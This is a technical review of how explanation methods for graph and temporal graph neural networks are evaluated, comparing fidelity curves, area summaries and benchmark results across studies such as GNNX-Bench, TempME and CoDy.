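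Another way to equalize size is to fix it before searching for an explanation. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area of the image that an explanation may cover, looks for the region of that area with the greatest effect on the model, and repeats the search for other areas. This avoids choosing a penalty that trades effect against size, but it requires a new search at every size, while a ranking needs only one.

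The deletion and insertion areas are still used. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) computes them for each image and averages the results. It also computes variants that plot accuracy instead of probability or blur the starting image segment by segment.

### A few cut-offs for text

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that justify each answer. It uses two fidelity scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. These are the probability versions of fid+ and fid−, respectively, with fid− treated as a loss, so a good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

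When a method scores every word, ERASER measures the drops at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages them. This takes far fewer runs of the model than a full curve, but the average isn't an area, because the cut-offs are unevenly spaced. In an invented example, removing those shares of a film review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.30. If straight lines join the same points, starting from a drop of zero at size zero, the area under them divided by the range of sizes, 0.5, is 0.44. The average is lower because three of its five measurements are at sizes of 10% or less. That weighting seems reasonable if readers want short explanations.

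### From separate scores to equal sizes on graphs

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues introduced fidelity and sparsity as measures for explanations of graph models in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They adapted five methods from image research, including Grad-CAM, and measured the effect of removing the nodes each method marked as important. They reported sparsity as a separate score, so a method that marked more nodes could look better on fidelity and worse on sparsity, and readers had to weigh the two themselves.

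In their survey, Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of fidelity at several levels of sparsity. Amara and colleagues describe the survey as the first attempt at an evaluation framework that doesn't require known correct explanations, but note that it left out simple baselines, such as ranking edges by their distance from the node being classified.

Fidelity at equal size also depends on how the explanation is removed from the graph. SubgraphX searches for an important connected part of the graph and scores it with Shapley values. The original SubgraphX paper measured fidelity by setting the features of the selected nodes to zero, which left the edges in place, so those nodes could still pass messages. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj and colleagues instead blocked the messages along the selected edges, and SubgraphX's fidelity fell considerably.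 Their own method, RCExplainer, had the highest fidelity at every sparsity they tested on three datasets. This test suits RCExplainer because it was trained to find edges whose deletion changes the prediction.

Evaluators also have to decide what "equal size" means. Amara and colleagues distinguish three ways of cutting a list of scored edges:

- Keeping a fixed percentage gives larger explanations on larger graphs.
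- Keeping every edge above a fixed score gives different sizes for different methods, because some methods give high scores much more freely than others.
- Keeping the top k edges limits every explanation to the same number, whatever the graph or method.

They chose the third because people can take in only a limited number of edges. It has a drawback when graphs vary in size, since ten edges may be half of one graph and a tenth of another.

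A comparison at one size can hide a change in ranking. In *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested their explainer, TAGE, on models that predict properties of molecules and functions of proteins. They varied the score threshold and plotted the drop in probability against sparsity. TAGE did better than the other explainers that require training on two of the molecular tasks and two of the protein tasks. On another protein task and a third molecular task, which was to predict activity against HIV, it was more effective only when the explanations were small. A reader couldn't see this dependence on size from their table for a single controlled sparsity, where TAGE has a fidelity of 0.595 on the HIV task and PGExplainer has 0.473.

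### Methods that give no ranking

For SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, which don't rank edges, Bajaj and colleagues compared samples with similar sparsity. This removes most of the difference in size but may bias the comparison. If a method chooses the size of each explanation, its small explanations may come mainly from predictions that are easy to explain, while a competitor's explanations of the same size may come from a more typical mixture. Comparing both methods on the same predictions, with the competitor's ranking cut to the size the first method chose, would avoid this.

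Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, ranked edges for SubgraphX by taking its 20 best subgraphs for each prediction and counting how many of them contained each edge. This ranking lets SubgraphX appear on the same curve as the other explainers, but the counts can take only 21 values, so ties are likely. The top ten edges also may not form any subgraph that SubgraphX proposed, so a poor result could be due to the conversion as much as to SubgraphX itself.

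SubgraphX needed about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, so Kosan and colleagues ran it only on the test graphs, while their main results for the other factual explainers cover whole datasets. They warn that this difference may introduce bias or noise.

Converting nodes to edges also affects explanation size. When a method selects nodes, Bajaj and colleagues count all the edges between them as its explanation. Five nodes may have four edges between them or as many as ten, so explanations with the same number of nodes can differ considerably in size when measured in edges.

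### GNNX-Bench: one set of curves and one set of points

Kosan and colleagues tested seven factual and four counterfactual explainers, mostly on graph classification. The datasets include molecules, proteins and networks of film actors.

For the factual explainers, the researchers kept the highest-scoring edges at a range of sizes and measured sufficiency, the share of graphs whose label stayed the same. This is the label version of fid−. No explainer led on every dataset. RCExplainer did very well on Mutag, a set of 188 molecules, but poorly on the actor networks in IMDB-B. Sufficiency sometimes fell as explanations grew, as it did for PGExplainer on Mutag. The researchers then averaged sufficiency over the sizes, which is close to dividing the area under the curve by the range of sizes. On that basis they recommended RCExplainer and GNNExplainer.

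Fixing the size also makes it possible to check whether an explainer selects the same edges when its training starts from a different random seed. The overlap between two explanations is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in either one. With ten-edge explanations on IMDB-B, RCExplainer scored between 0.70 and 0.75, or about eight shared edges, and GNNExplainer scored 0.18 or 0.19, or about three. GNNExplainer's sufficiency nevertheless changed little between runs, so quite different explanations can give almost the same point on the curve.

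Kosan and colleagues also measured necessity, removing between one and ten edges. As expected, necessity rose with the number of edges removed, but it was low on IMDB-B and the protein dataset. They suggest this is partly because the graphs in those datasets are larger. The average Mutag graph has about 20 edges and the average IMDB-B graph about 97, so removing ten edges takes away roughly half of a Mutag graph but a tenth of an IMDB-B graph. Curves plotted against the number of edges are therefore comparable between explainers on one dataset, but much less so between datasets.

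The counterfactual explainers received no size parameter. Each one searched for a change that would flip the label, and the evaluators counted the edges it changed. The table gives the average number of changed edges and the share of graphs whose label flipped, which is one minus the sufficiency that Kosan and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
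| Mutag | 20 | 60%, 1.10 edges | 10%, 1.00 | 45%, 17.15 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 60%, 1.01 | 50%, 2.78 | Out of memory |
| AIDS | 16 | 9%, 1.00 | 2%, 5.25 | 16%, 164.9 |
| Proteins | 73 | 4%, 1.00 | 0%, none found | Out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 28%, 1.00 | 19%, 8.57 | 4%, 218.62 |

RCExplainer flipped more labels than CF² on all five datasets, and did so with fewer changes on every dataset except Mutag, where CF² flipped very few labels. Its lead over CLEAR on Mutag is less certain because the test portion has only about 19 molecules. With two other random seeds, RCExplainer's success rate fell to 40% and 45%, while CLEAR's was 45% and 35%.

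Counterfactual explainers' results cannot go on the factual explainers' curves. A factual curve has a fidelity score at every size, because the evaluator can cut each ranking anywhere and include every graph in the average. A counterfactual explainer provides only one point, given by its success rate and average explanation size. Drawing a curve would require smaller and larger versions of each explanation, which the explainer never produced, and removing an edge from a minimal counterfactual undoes its effect.

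The size averages also cover different graphs for different methods, because they include only successful explanations. CF² has no average for Proteins because it has no successful explanations there. On AIDS, which has about 200 test graphs, RCExplainer's average comes from about 18 graphs and CF²'s from about four. In contrast, a factual explainer whose explanations are cut to five edges is tested on every graph, including those that have no small explanation.

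Size here means the number of edges kept for the factual explainers and the number changed for the counterfactual ones. CLEAR can add edges as well as delete them, which let it change about ten times as many edges on the AIDS dataset as an average graph contains. Its counterfactuals still kept 66% of the original edges, which suggests that most of the changes were additions. Such an explanation can't be plotted on a sparsity axis that runs from 0 to 1.

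A cumulative area is possible for explainers that only delete edges. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer's counterfactuals kept 96% of the edges on average and CF²'s kept 90%. If these averages cover only the successes, as the sizes appear to, the areas are 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.58 and 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. These areas can rank the two counterfactual methods, but they aren't comparable with the average height of a factual explainer's sufficiency curve.

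The benchmark also covers node classification, where one result shows the limits of comparing methods at a single point. On the synthetic dataset BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 63% of labels with 1.37 edges on average, and CF² flipped 75% with 4.24. Of the edges CF-GNNExplainer chose, 91.5% belonged to the known correct explanation, compared with 68.9% for CF². Kosan and colleagues conclude that CF-GNNExplainer consistently performs better, but on this dataset it flipped fewer labels. The published standard deviation for CF²'s success rate, 0.88, is too large to be correct for a proportion, so it can't be used to judge how reliable CF²'s lead in flipped labels is.

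A smaller counterfactual isn't always more useful. For one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer changed one edge, while CF² changed three and removed the entire NO₂ group. The chemists the researchers consulted preferred the larger explanation because it removed the structure that makes the molecule mutagenic.

### GraphFramEx: different leaders for different needs

Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers for node classification on synthetic graphs, ten public datasets and a graph of eBay transactions. They cut explanations to sizes from 1 to 100 edges, but their overall ranking uses explanations of ten edges. They rank the explainers by characterization score, which combines necessity and sufficiency, averaged over the public datasets and four settings. The settings differ in whether explanations keep their edge weights and whether fidelity is measured against the true label or the model's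 prediction.

Saliency, a simple gradient method, ranked first overall and was the most efficient. It was best at finding necessary explanations, but Occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank did better on sufficiency. Occlusion, which scores each edge by the effect of removing it, had the best combined score when the aim was to explain the model's own prediction with unweighted edges, but it was much slower than Saliency. When explaining the model's predictions, Saliency did worse than Occlusion on three of the ten datasets. Amara and colleagues conclude that no method dominates on every criterion. They held explanation size constant at ten edges, so differences in size are unlikely to be the reason.

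PageRank was among the better methods for sufficient explanations, even though it ranks edges by their position relative to the target node and doesn't use the model. Most of the twelve methods did well on sufficiency, but only Saliency, Occlusion and ranking by distance reached a fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. High sufficiency at ten edges on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the model works.

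The ranking changed again with the data. PageRank had the best characterization score on the synthetic graphs, where the correct explanation is a small pattern around the target node, but not on the public datasets. On the eBay graph, where the task was to explain correctly identified fraud, GNNExplainer was clearly the best. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the way it scores edges and node features separately, both of which carry information about fraud.

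## Benchmarks that vary explanation size on temporal graphs

Studies of temporal graph explainers also measure fidelity at a series of explanation sizes, but they use different fidelity scores, stop at different sizes and explain different target models. The same explainer can have an area under the curve of 86% in one paper and −0.72 in another, on the same dataset and the same kind of model.

### T-GNNExplainer: a curve from a search

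T-GNNExplainer searches for a combination of past events that supports the prediction. A navigator, a small network trained beforehand, estimates which candidate events matter. An explorer uses these estimates to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many combinations and concentrates on the parts of the search that have produced high rewards so far. The reward is based on fidelity.

*TempME* uses the same fidelity score and gives its formula. If f(·) is the logit that the model outputs from a given input, G is the full history and X is the explanation, then

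fidelity = f(X) − f(G) when the model predicts "yes"

fidelity = f(G) − f(X) when the model predicts "no"

An explanation scores zero if it reproduces the logit exactly. For a "yes" prediction with a logit of 2.0, an explanation that gives 2.6 scores 0.6, and one that gives 1.5 scores −0.5. Sussek and Heindorf's logit score has the same form but uses the true label instead of the predicted one, so the two scores have opposite signs whenever the model is wrong.

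The search tests many sets of different sizes, so an evaluator can draw a curve without a ranking of events by taking, at each size limit, the best score among the tested sets no larger than that limit. In an invented example with ten candidate events, the search tests a set of three that scores 0.4, a set of five that scores 0.6 and a set of eight that scores 0.1. With size measured as a fraction of the candidates, the curve is at 0.4 from size 0.3, rises to 0.6 at size 0.5 and stays there, because the set of five also fits within every larger limit.

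A curve drawn this way can never fall, and each point on it shows the best score among many sets, while a ranking supplies only one set at each size. If the search selects sets by the same score that the plot shows, its lead over a ranking comes partly from testing more sets.

The search restarts for every prediction. *TempME* reports that, with TGAT as the target model, the search took an average of 27 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia edits and 84 seconds on Reddit posts. The TempME method took less than 0.2 seconds on both because it trains once and then applies what it learned to new predictions.

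### TempME: 16 sizes from 0 to 0.3

TempME builds its explanations from motifs so that the events in them are connected. Starting from each of the two nodes in the predicted event, it steps back in time, picking an event that involves that node and then earlier events that involve any node already reached, up to three events per motif. A neural network gives each motif an importance score between 0 and 1. The network is trained to select motifs that preserve the prediction while carrying as little other information as possible. Training also compares how often each pattern occurs in the graph and in a copy with the events in random order, so that a pattern doesn't seem important merely because it is common.

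*TempME* tests its method on three target models (TGAT, TGN and GraphMixer) and six datasets: Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts, Enron emails, messages between students, bill sponsorship in the US Senate and votes in the Canadian parliament. It measures fidelity at 16 explanation sizes, from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. Besides the logit score, it reports ACC-AUC, which Chen and colleagues later adopted. ACC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots how often explanations preserve the model's predicted label against explanation size.

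TempME had the largest ACC-AUC in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and target model. Its widest lead was on the student messages with TGAT, where it scored 76.5% and T-GNNExplainer scored 68.3%. On Wikipedia with the same model, they effectively tied at 85.81% and 85.74%, with standard deviations above half a percentage point. T-GNNExplainer was ahead on Enron with both TGAT and GraphMixer. This may be partly because many Enron emails have the same sender, recipient and time, and TempME cannot put two simultaneous events in one motif.

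Some simple methods did worse than choosing events at random. On the student messages with TGAT, keeping the events with the highest attention weights preserved 27% of predictions on average, compared with 55% for randomly chosen events.

The logit curves show a difference between target models that does not appear in the ACC-AUC table. On Wikipedia, fidelity falls at first with TGAT but not with the other two models. *TempME* interprets this as a sign that TGAT prioritizes a small set of events, perhaps 1% of the history, while the other two models use more of it. Sussek and Heindorf instead attribute the fall to the artificial events that TGAT uses in depleted graphs.

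The settings in *TempME* fit the second account better. Each layer lets a model use events one step further away in the graph, and TGAT typically had two or three layers, while TGN and GraphMixer did well with one. The curves could therefore differ because of the models' depth, in which case they would be weak evidence of how many events each model relies on.

### GRExplainer: a curve with an unstated end

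Li and colleagues measure what happens when the explanation is removed. Their explainer, GRExplainer, orders the nodes around the predicted event, by time if the data are a stream of events. A recurrent neural network then goes through the nodes one at a time and estimates the probability of a link between each node and the earlier ones. This tends to produce connected explanations.

Their score is the continuous version of fid+. With fid+(s) for its value at size s, the area is

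AUFSC = ∫₀^λ fid+(s) ds

The definition requires only that the upper limit λ be at most 1, but the results narrow the range, because an area can't exceed λ times the highest point of its curve. On Bitcoin-OTC, a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin users, GRExplainer has an area of 0.558 and a best fid+ of 0.890, so λ must be at least about 0.6. On Reddit-Binary, a set of discussion networks, GNNExplainer has an area of −0.063 and a best fid+ of −0.072. Because this best fid+ is negative, the same limit on the area means that λ must be below about 0.9.

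The upper bound assumes that the curve starts at the smallest non-empty explanation, since deleting nothing gives a fid+ of 0. If all the datasets share one limit, it is between roughly 0.6 and 0.9, at least twice the range in *TempME*.

The areas for TGAT and TGN are:

| Explainer | TGAT, Reddit | TGAT, Wikipedia | TGAT, MOOC | TGN, Reddit | TGN, Wikipedia | TGN, MOOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
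| T-GNNExplainer | −1.738 | −0.992 | −0.590 | −2.653 | −0.696 | −1.123 |
| TempME | −0.650 | −0.718 | −0.178 | −0.714 | −0.429 | −0.479 |
| GRExplainer | −0.412 | −0.252 | 0.326 | −2.308 | −0.250 | 0.957 |

MOOC records students' activity on an online education platform. GRExplainer has the highest area in five of the six columns, but 16 of the 18 areas are negative. A negative area means that, averaged over sizes, deleting the explanation strengthened the model's support for the label. Deleting the events that a prediction depends on should weaken it. An explainer that always picked events with no effect on the model would score 0 and come first in all four Reddit and Wikipedia columns. The areas in those columns show which of the three explainers did least badly, but they are poor evidence that any of them found the events behind the predictions.

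GRExplainer's best fid+ at any single size is positive in all six columns. On Wikipedia with TGAT, it reaches 0.567 even though the area is −0.252, so the explanations were useful at some sizes and counterproductive at others. Readers need the curve to tell which sizes were useful.

GRExplainer's training penalizes large explanations, and the effect of this penalty also depends on explanation size. On Bitcoin-OTC, a version without the penalty had higher fidelity at sizes from 0.07 to 0.28. The penalty is meant to encourage concise explanations, so it would be expected to help in this range.

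Li and colleagues used small samples, explaining 100 predictions on most datasets, 47 on Bitcoin-OTC and only 11 on Bitcoin-Alpha. Bitcoin-Alpha is the trust network where the methods ranked differently by peak and by area, but 11 predictions are too few to support either ranking.

### Shapley values over the full range

Sussek and Heindorf integrate their sufficiency scores from 0 to 1. Their Event Explainer estimates Shapley values by running the target model on a sample of event subsets and fitting a linear model to the outputs. It ranks events by the absolute value of their contribution, so an event that counts against the prediction can rank highly. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the model's output.

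Their Feature Explainer further divides an event's contribution among its features, time and source node. This takes about 50 seconds per event, so the researchers apply it only to the Event Explainer's three highest-ranked events. Because it can keep part of an event, the size of its explanations is harder to express as a number of whole events.

The researchers averaged over 200 explanations at each size. With events deleted, the areas for the score −|P(G) − P(X)| were:

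| Explainer | TGAT, MOOC | TGN, MOOC | TGAT, Wikipedia | TGAT, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | −0.3169 | −0.2100 | −0.1299 | −0.2270 |
| TempME | −0.0791 | −0.1395 | −0.0563 | −0.0823 |
| Event Explainer | −0.0671 | −0.0742 | −0.0484 | −0.0836 |
| Feature Explainer | −0.0672 | −0.0490 | −0.0452 | −0.0815 |

On Wikipedia, the model's probability moved by an average of 4.8 percentage points over all sizes with the Event Explainer and 5.6 with TempME. The 0.8-point gap could be much larger among small explanations. If the two methods differed only at sizes up to 0.1, they would differ by about 8 points there on average. Sussek and Heindorf plot the lower part of this curve separately, and TempME stays below the Shapley-based explainers.

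On Reddit, three of the four explainers are within about 0.002 of each other. The published areas have no standard deviations, so the order of those three is uncertain. The differences are much clearer with TGN on MOOC, where the Event Explainer leads TempME by 6.5 points and the Feature Explainer leads it by 9.

Sussek and Heindorf also tested altered versions of the two older methods. For T-GNNExplainer, they used the implementation with the 20-event limit and replaced its navigator with random choices, because the navigator works only with attention-based models. The public code for TempME's motif extraction was incomplete, so they reconstructed it from lines of code the developers had disabled. They note that their TempME results differ from the original curves. Their table is therefore good evidence about these versions but weaker evidence about the methods as first published.

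### MemExplainer: a test at each size

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu et al., 2026) introduces MemExplainer, which traces a TGN's prediction back through the node memories to the events that shaped them. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to divide the logit among recent events and the memory vectors of the nodes involved. It then follows each memory vector back through its updates and divides that vector's share among older events. The contributions of all the events add up to the logit.

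When it searches for the best set of a given size, MemExplainer measures closeness to the model's original output by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With p for the probability from the full history and q for the probability from the explanation, the divergence for a yes-or-no prediction is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

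This is zero when p and q are equal, and lower is better. It gives more weight to changes near certainty than the absolute difference does. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a KL of 0.037, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 gives 0.081, although both are absolute changes of 0.10.

Liu and colleagues report both the KL score and the absolute change in probability on nine datasets: four for predicting interactions, three for predicting node properties, and two for recognizing human actions in videos from the movement of body joints. MemExplainer had the best average on every dataset, and it kept its lead when the researchers changed how the TGN combines events or updates its memory.

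MemExplainer's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant in t-tests for 74% of comparisons on the absolute change in probability and 77% on KL.

The comparison uses explanations with the same number of events, but the methods choose those events from different sets. MemExplainer can select an old event that affected the prediction only through memory, while T-GNNExplainer and TempME disregard such events. Part of MemExplainer's lead may come from this wider choice. The wider choice is an advantage for someone explaining a TGN, but the lead doesn't show that MemExplainer would rank a common set of candidates better.

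### Replacing fidelity scores with preserved labels

Chen and colleagues doubt that areas based on the logit score are comparable across datasets and target models, and Sussek and Heindorf's results support this doubt. With TGAT as the target model, the Event Explainer's area on the logit score was −0.14 on MOOC, −0.42 on Wikipedia and −0.71 on Reddit, a fivefold range. On the absolute change in probability, the same explainer's areas were −0.067, −0.048 and −0.084. Its explanations are therefore three times worse on Wikipedia than on MOOC by the logit score, but better by the probability score. Sussek and Heindorf's synthetic dataset is a more extreme case because the model predicts a time, so fidelity is measured in units of time, and TempME's area is −17.4.

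The objection matters less within one dataset and target model, because multiplying every explainer's score by the same positive number changes the areas but not their order. A logit area can still rank two explainers of the same predictions, although explanations that inflate the model's confidence still get larger areas. The problem arises when a paper averages logit areas over datasets or treats a larger area on one dataset than on another as a sign of better explanations.

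ACC-AUC avoids the problem of scale by counting preserved labels. *TempME* reports values as high as 98.66%, so it must divide the area by the width of the size range, 0.3, as Chen and colleagues do. In both papers, ACC-AUC is therefore the average share of predictions preserved at explanation sizes from 0 to 0.3.

A fixed scale from 0 to 100% still doesn't make these averages comparable across target models, because chance performance differs. In *TempME*, random selection scores anywhere from 49% to 92%, depending on the dataset and model. The results for Wikipedia show the effect:

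| Target model | Random selection | TempME | Difference | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT | 70.91% | 85.81% | 14.90 | 51% |
| TGN | 91.90% | 95.80% | 3.90 | 48% |
| GraphMixer | 77.31% | 90.15% | 12.84 | 57% |

TempME's area is highest for TGN, but that is also where it improves least on random selection. The improvement for TGN is still the smallest when divided by the gap between random selection and a perfect score, as shown in the last column. *TempME* highlights that its ACC-AUC for TGN is above 90% on all six datasets, but this is less impressive given that random selection scores between 72% and 92% on them.

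Chen and colleagues' method, ST-TGExplainer, is a temporal graph neural network that explains its own predictions. It selects events from the recent history, separates repeated interactions from new ones, and predicts from the selection. It had the highest ACC-AUC on five of the six datasets, with a nine-point lead on the student messages dataset.

But ST-TGExplainer's area measures how well its own predictions are preserved, while the areas for TempME, T-GNNExplainer and most of the other methods are based on GraphMixer's predictions. The table has no random baseline for ST-TGExplainer's predictions. On Wikipedia, the random baseline differed by up to 21 points between target models, so a nine-point lead could come partly from predictions that are easier to preserve.

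The GraphMixer figures also appear to come from the earlier paper. Six of the methods have the same average and standard deviation in both papers on every dataset (36 matching pairs), although the stated grids differ by a factor of ten. GraphMixer was trained differently in the two papers. Its average precision, a measure of how well it predicts interactions, was 69% on Enron in *TempME* and 82% in Chen and colleagues' paper. The explanations in those six rows are therefore probably of a weaker model than the one in the newer paper.

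### Which areas can be compared

The studies made the following choices:

| Study | Input to the model | Score | Sizes | Summary | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TempME* | Explanation only | Share of labels preserved; logit change | 0 to 0.3, 16 levels | Average height for labels; plots for logits | TGAT, TGN, GraphMixer |
| Li and colleagues | History without the explanation | Change in output, probably logits | 0 to an unstated limit | Area, apparently undivided | EvolveGCN, TGAT, TGN |
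| Sussek and Heindorf | Explanation only | Four scores, including absolute change in probability and logit change | 0 to 1 | Area, equal to average height | TGAT, and TGN on MOOC |
| Chen and colleagues | Explanation only | Share of labels preserved | 0 to 0.3, 151 levels | Average height | ST-TGExplainer itself, GraphMixer |
| Liu and colleagues | Explanation only | KL divergence; absolute change in probability | Separate sizes | Average and standard deviation at each size | TGN |

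EvolveGCN, which appears only in the second row, reads a temporal graph as a series of snapshots.

Areas within one row are comparable if they use the same score, dataset and target model. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. The two studies that report ACC-AUC match most closely, but the newer one seems to have taken most of its figures from the older one, and its new figures concern other models' predictions. Sussek and Heindorf use the absolute change in probability, as do Liu and colleagues with the opposite sign, but the two papers use different denominators for explanation size.

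Three of the studies tested both TempME and T-GNNExplainer on Wikipedia with TGAT, which makes it possible to see what carries over from one to another:

| Study and score | TempME | T-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| *TempME*, labels preserved | 85.81% | 85.74% |
| Li and colleagues, change in output after deletion | −0.718 | −0.992 |
| Sussek and Heindorf, absolute change in probability | −0.0563 | −0.1299 |
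| Sussek and Heindorf, logit change | −0.4377 | 0.7639 |

Differences between numbers in different rows are meaningless, but the order of the two methods can be compared across rows. TempME is ahead in the first three rows, though only very slightly in the first. T-GNNExplainer is ahead in the last, on the score that rises with added confidence. The main evidence for TempME on this dataset is its lead in the second and third rows, which test necessity and sufficiency separately.

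## Comparing factual and counterfactual explainers that choose their own size

Gomm and colleagues used the cumulative curve to compare counterfactual explainers with factual ones on temporal graphs, because an evaluator can't trim counterfactual explanations to a common size. Their main method, CoDy (Counterfactual Explainer for Dynamic Graphs), searches for a small set of past events whose removal flips the prediction. They knew of no earlier counterfactual explainer for graphs given as streams of events, so they also built a simpler one, GreeDy, as a baseline.

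### How CoDy and GreeDy search

Both methods explore a tree of possible removals. The root is the full history. Each of its children leaves out one candidate event, each grandchild leaves out two, and so on. To test a node, the explainer runs the target model on the history without that node's events and measures how far the logit moves towards the opposite label. If p is the original logit and p′ the new one, the shift is

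Δ = p − p′ when the model originally predicts "yes"

Δ = p′ − p when the model originally predicts "no"

The label flips when Δ is larger than the absolute value of p.

GreeDy follows a single path down the tree. In each round it tests removing each of several events (up to ten in the experiments) and removes the one that shifts the logit most. It stops when the label flips or when none of the tested removals moves the logit any further. In an example from the paper, with three tests per round, the original logit is 2.854. Removing event 2 lowers it to 1.996, removing event 1 as well lowers it to 0.816, and removing event 5 takes it to −0.052, which flips the label, so the explanation is events 1, 2 and 5. GreeDy never puts an event back, so it can't determine whether removing only two of the three would have been enough.

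CoDy can return to branches that it left earlier. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which T-GNNExplainer also uses, and repeats four steps:

1. Selection: CoDy starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest selection score until it reaches an untested node. The selection score combines how promising a branch has looked so far with a bonus for branches that CoDy has rarely visited.
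2. Simulation: CoDy runs the target model without the node's events and gives the node a score of Δ/|p|, or zero if the logit moved the wrong way. A score above 1 means that the label flipped.
3. Expansion: If the label did not flip, CoDy adds child nodes that each leave out one more event. If it did, CoDy saves the set and stops searching below it, because every set there would be larger.
4. Backpropagation: CoDy updates the scores of the nodes above, so that each reflects the average result of the tests in its branch.

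At the end, CoDy returns the smallest set that flipped the label. If several are equally small, it picks the one with the largest shift. If no set flipped the label, CoDy falls back on the set with the largest shift. GreeDy also returns its best set when it fails. These fallback explanations count as failures for fid+, but they can still succeed on fid−.

*Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024, preprint) illustrates the search with three candidate events and a logit of 3.179. CoDy first follows a branch that starts by removing event 2 and ends with all three removed. It then returns to the top of the tree and finds that removing event 1 alone flips the prediction.

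A selection policy tells each method which events to try first. There are four:

- The random policy orders the events by chance.
- The temporal policy starts with the most recent events.
- The spatio-temporal policy starts with the events closest to the predicted one in the graph, and orders equally close events by recency.
- The event-impact policy first removes every candidate on its own, and then starts with those that shifted the logit most.

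The policy matters much more for GreeDy than for CoDy, because it determines which ten events GreeDy tests in a round. CoDy uses it only to choose between nodes with equal scores. Switching from the random to the spatio-temporal policy raised AUFSC+ by an average of 485% for GreeDy and 36.7% for CoDy.

### How often removing the explanation flips the prediction

Gomm and colleagues used three datasets: 59,835 messages between students (UCI-Messages), the forum posts described earlier (UCI-Forums) and 157,474 Wikipedia edits. Their main results are for TGN, and the results for TGAT are in an appendix. They analyzed correct and incorrect predictions separately because explanations of the two may differ.

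The factual baselines were T-GNNExplainer, which chooses the size of each explanation, and PGExplainer, which they fixed at a sparsity of 0.2. They left out TempME because it works with motifs and its public code was incomplete. CoDy and GreeDy chose from up to 64 candidate events and T-GNNExplainer from 30. The AUFSC+ results for TGN include:

| Explainer | Messages, correct | Forums, correct | Wikipedia, correct | Messages, incorrect | Forums, incorrect | Wikipedia, incorrect |
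|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GreeDy, random | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GreeDy, spatio-temporal | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CoDy, random | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| CoDy, spatio-temporal | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
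| CoDy, event-impact | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

A version of CoDy has the largest area in four columns and ties with GreeDy in a fifth. GreeDy is slightly ahead on correct forum predictions.

CoDy's areas are close to its raw fidelity because its explanations are small. On incorrect Wikipedia predictions, for example, the spatio-temporal version has a fid+ of 0.53 and an area of 0.50. T-GNNExplainer has a fid+ of 0.22 on the same predictions but an area of only 0.10. This implies that the explanations that flipped the label contained about 55% of the candidates on average, compared with 43% for all of its explanations. Larger explanations were more likely to flip a prediction, but they add less to the area when they do.

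Even CoDy usually fails on correct predictions. With its best policy, it flipped 20% of them on the messages dataset and 18% on Wikipedia. It flipped incorrect predictions at least twice as often on these two datasets. Gomm and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction often comes from misleading events that a search can find, while most of the history supports a correct prediction. Alternatively, wrong predictions may lie closer to the threshold, so that a smaller shift flips them. Comparing predictions with similar original logits would help separate these possibilities. Neither fits the results on the forums dataset, where spatio-temporal CoDy flipped 44% of correct predictions and 36% of incorrect ones.

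### CoDy searches for what AUFSC+ rewards

The cumulative area (AUFSC+) scores each success as one minus its size, so the highest-scoring explanation of a prediction is the smallest set that flips it. Of the sets it tests, CoDy returns the smallest that flips the prediction, so none of the others would give a larger AUFSC+.

The factual explainers have a different goal. T-GNNExplainer searches for events that support the prediction, and PGExplainer learns to select the parts of a graph that carry the most information about the prediction. The events they select can be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary. Suppose a student posts on the same forum every day and the model predicts another post. Ten of the earlier posts may be enough to reproduce the prediction, but deleting those ten may leave it unchanged, because the other posts also support it.

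T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC+ was on average 75% lower than spatio-temporal CoDy's. This is good evidence that someone who wants small counterfactuals should use a method that looks for them, but weak evidence that T-GNNExplainer is bad at finding the events that support a prediction. Comparing CoDy with GreeDy is a better test of CoDy's search, since both methods try to flip the label.

### The 16% gain over GreeDy

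The published abstract of the paper by Gomm and colleagues reports a 16% improvement in AUFSC+ over the strongest baseline. The figure compares CoDy with that baseline, GreeDy, both using the spatio-temporal policy. Dividing CoDy's area by GreeDy's in each column of the table above gives ratios of 1.00, 0.98, 1.33, 1.05, 1.21 and 1.35, with a mean of 1.154, or a gain of 15.4%. Dividing CoDy's mean area (0.337) by GreeDy's (0.297) gives a gain of 13.5%.

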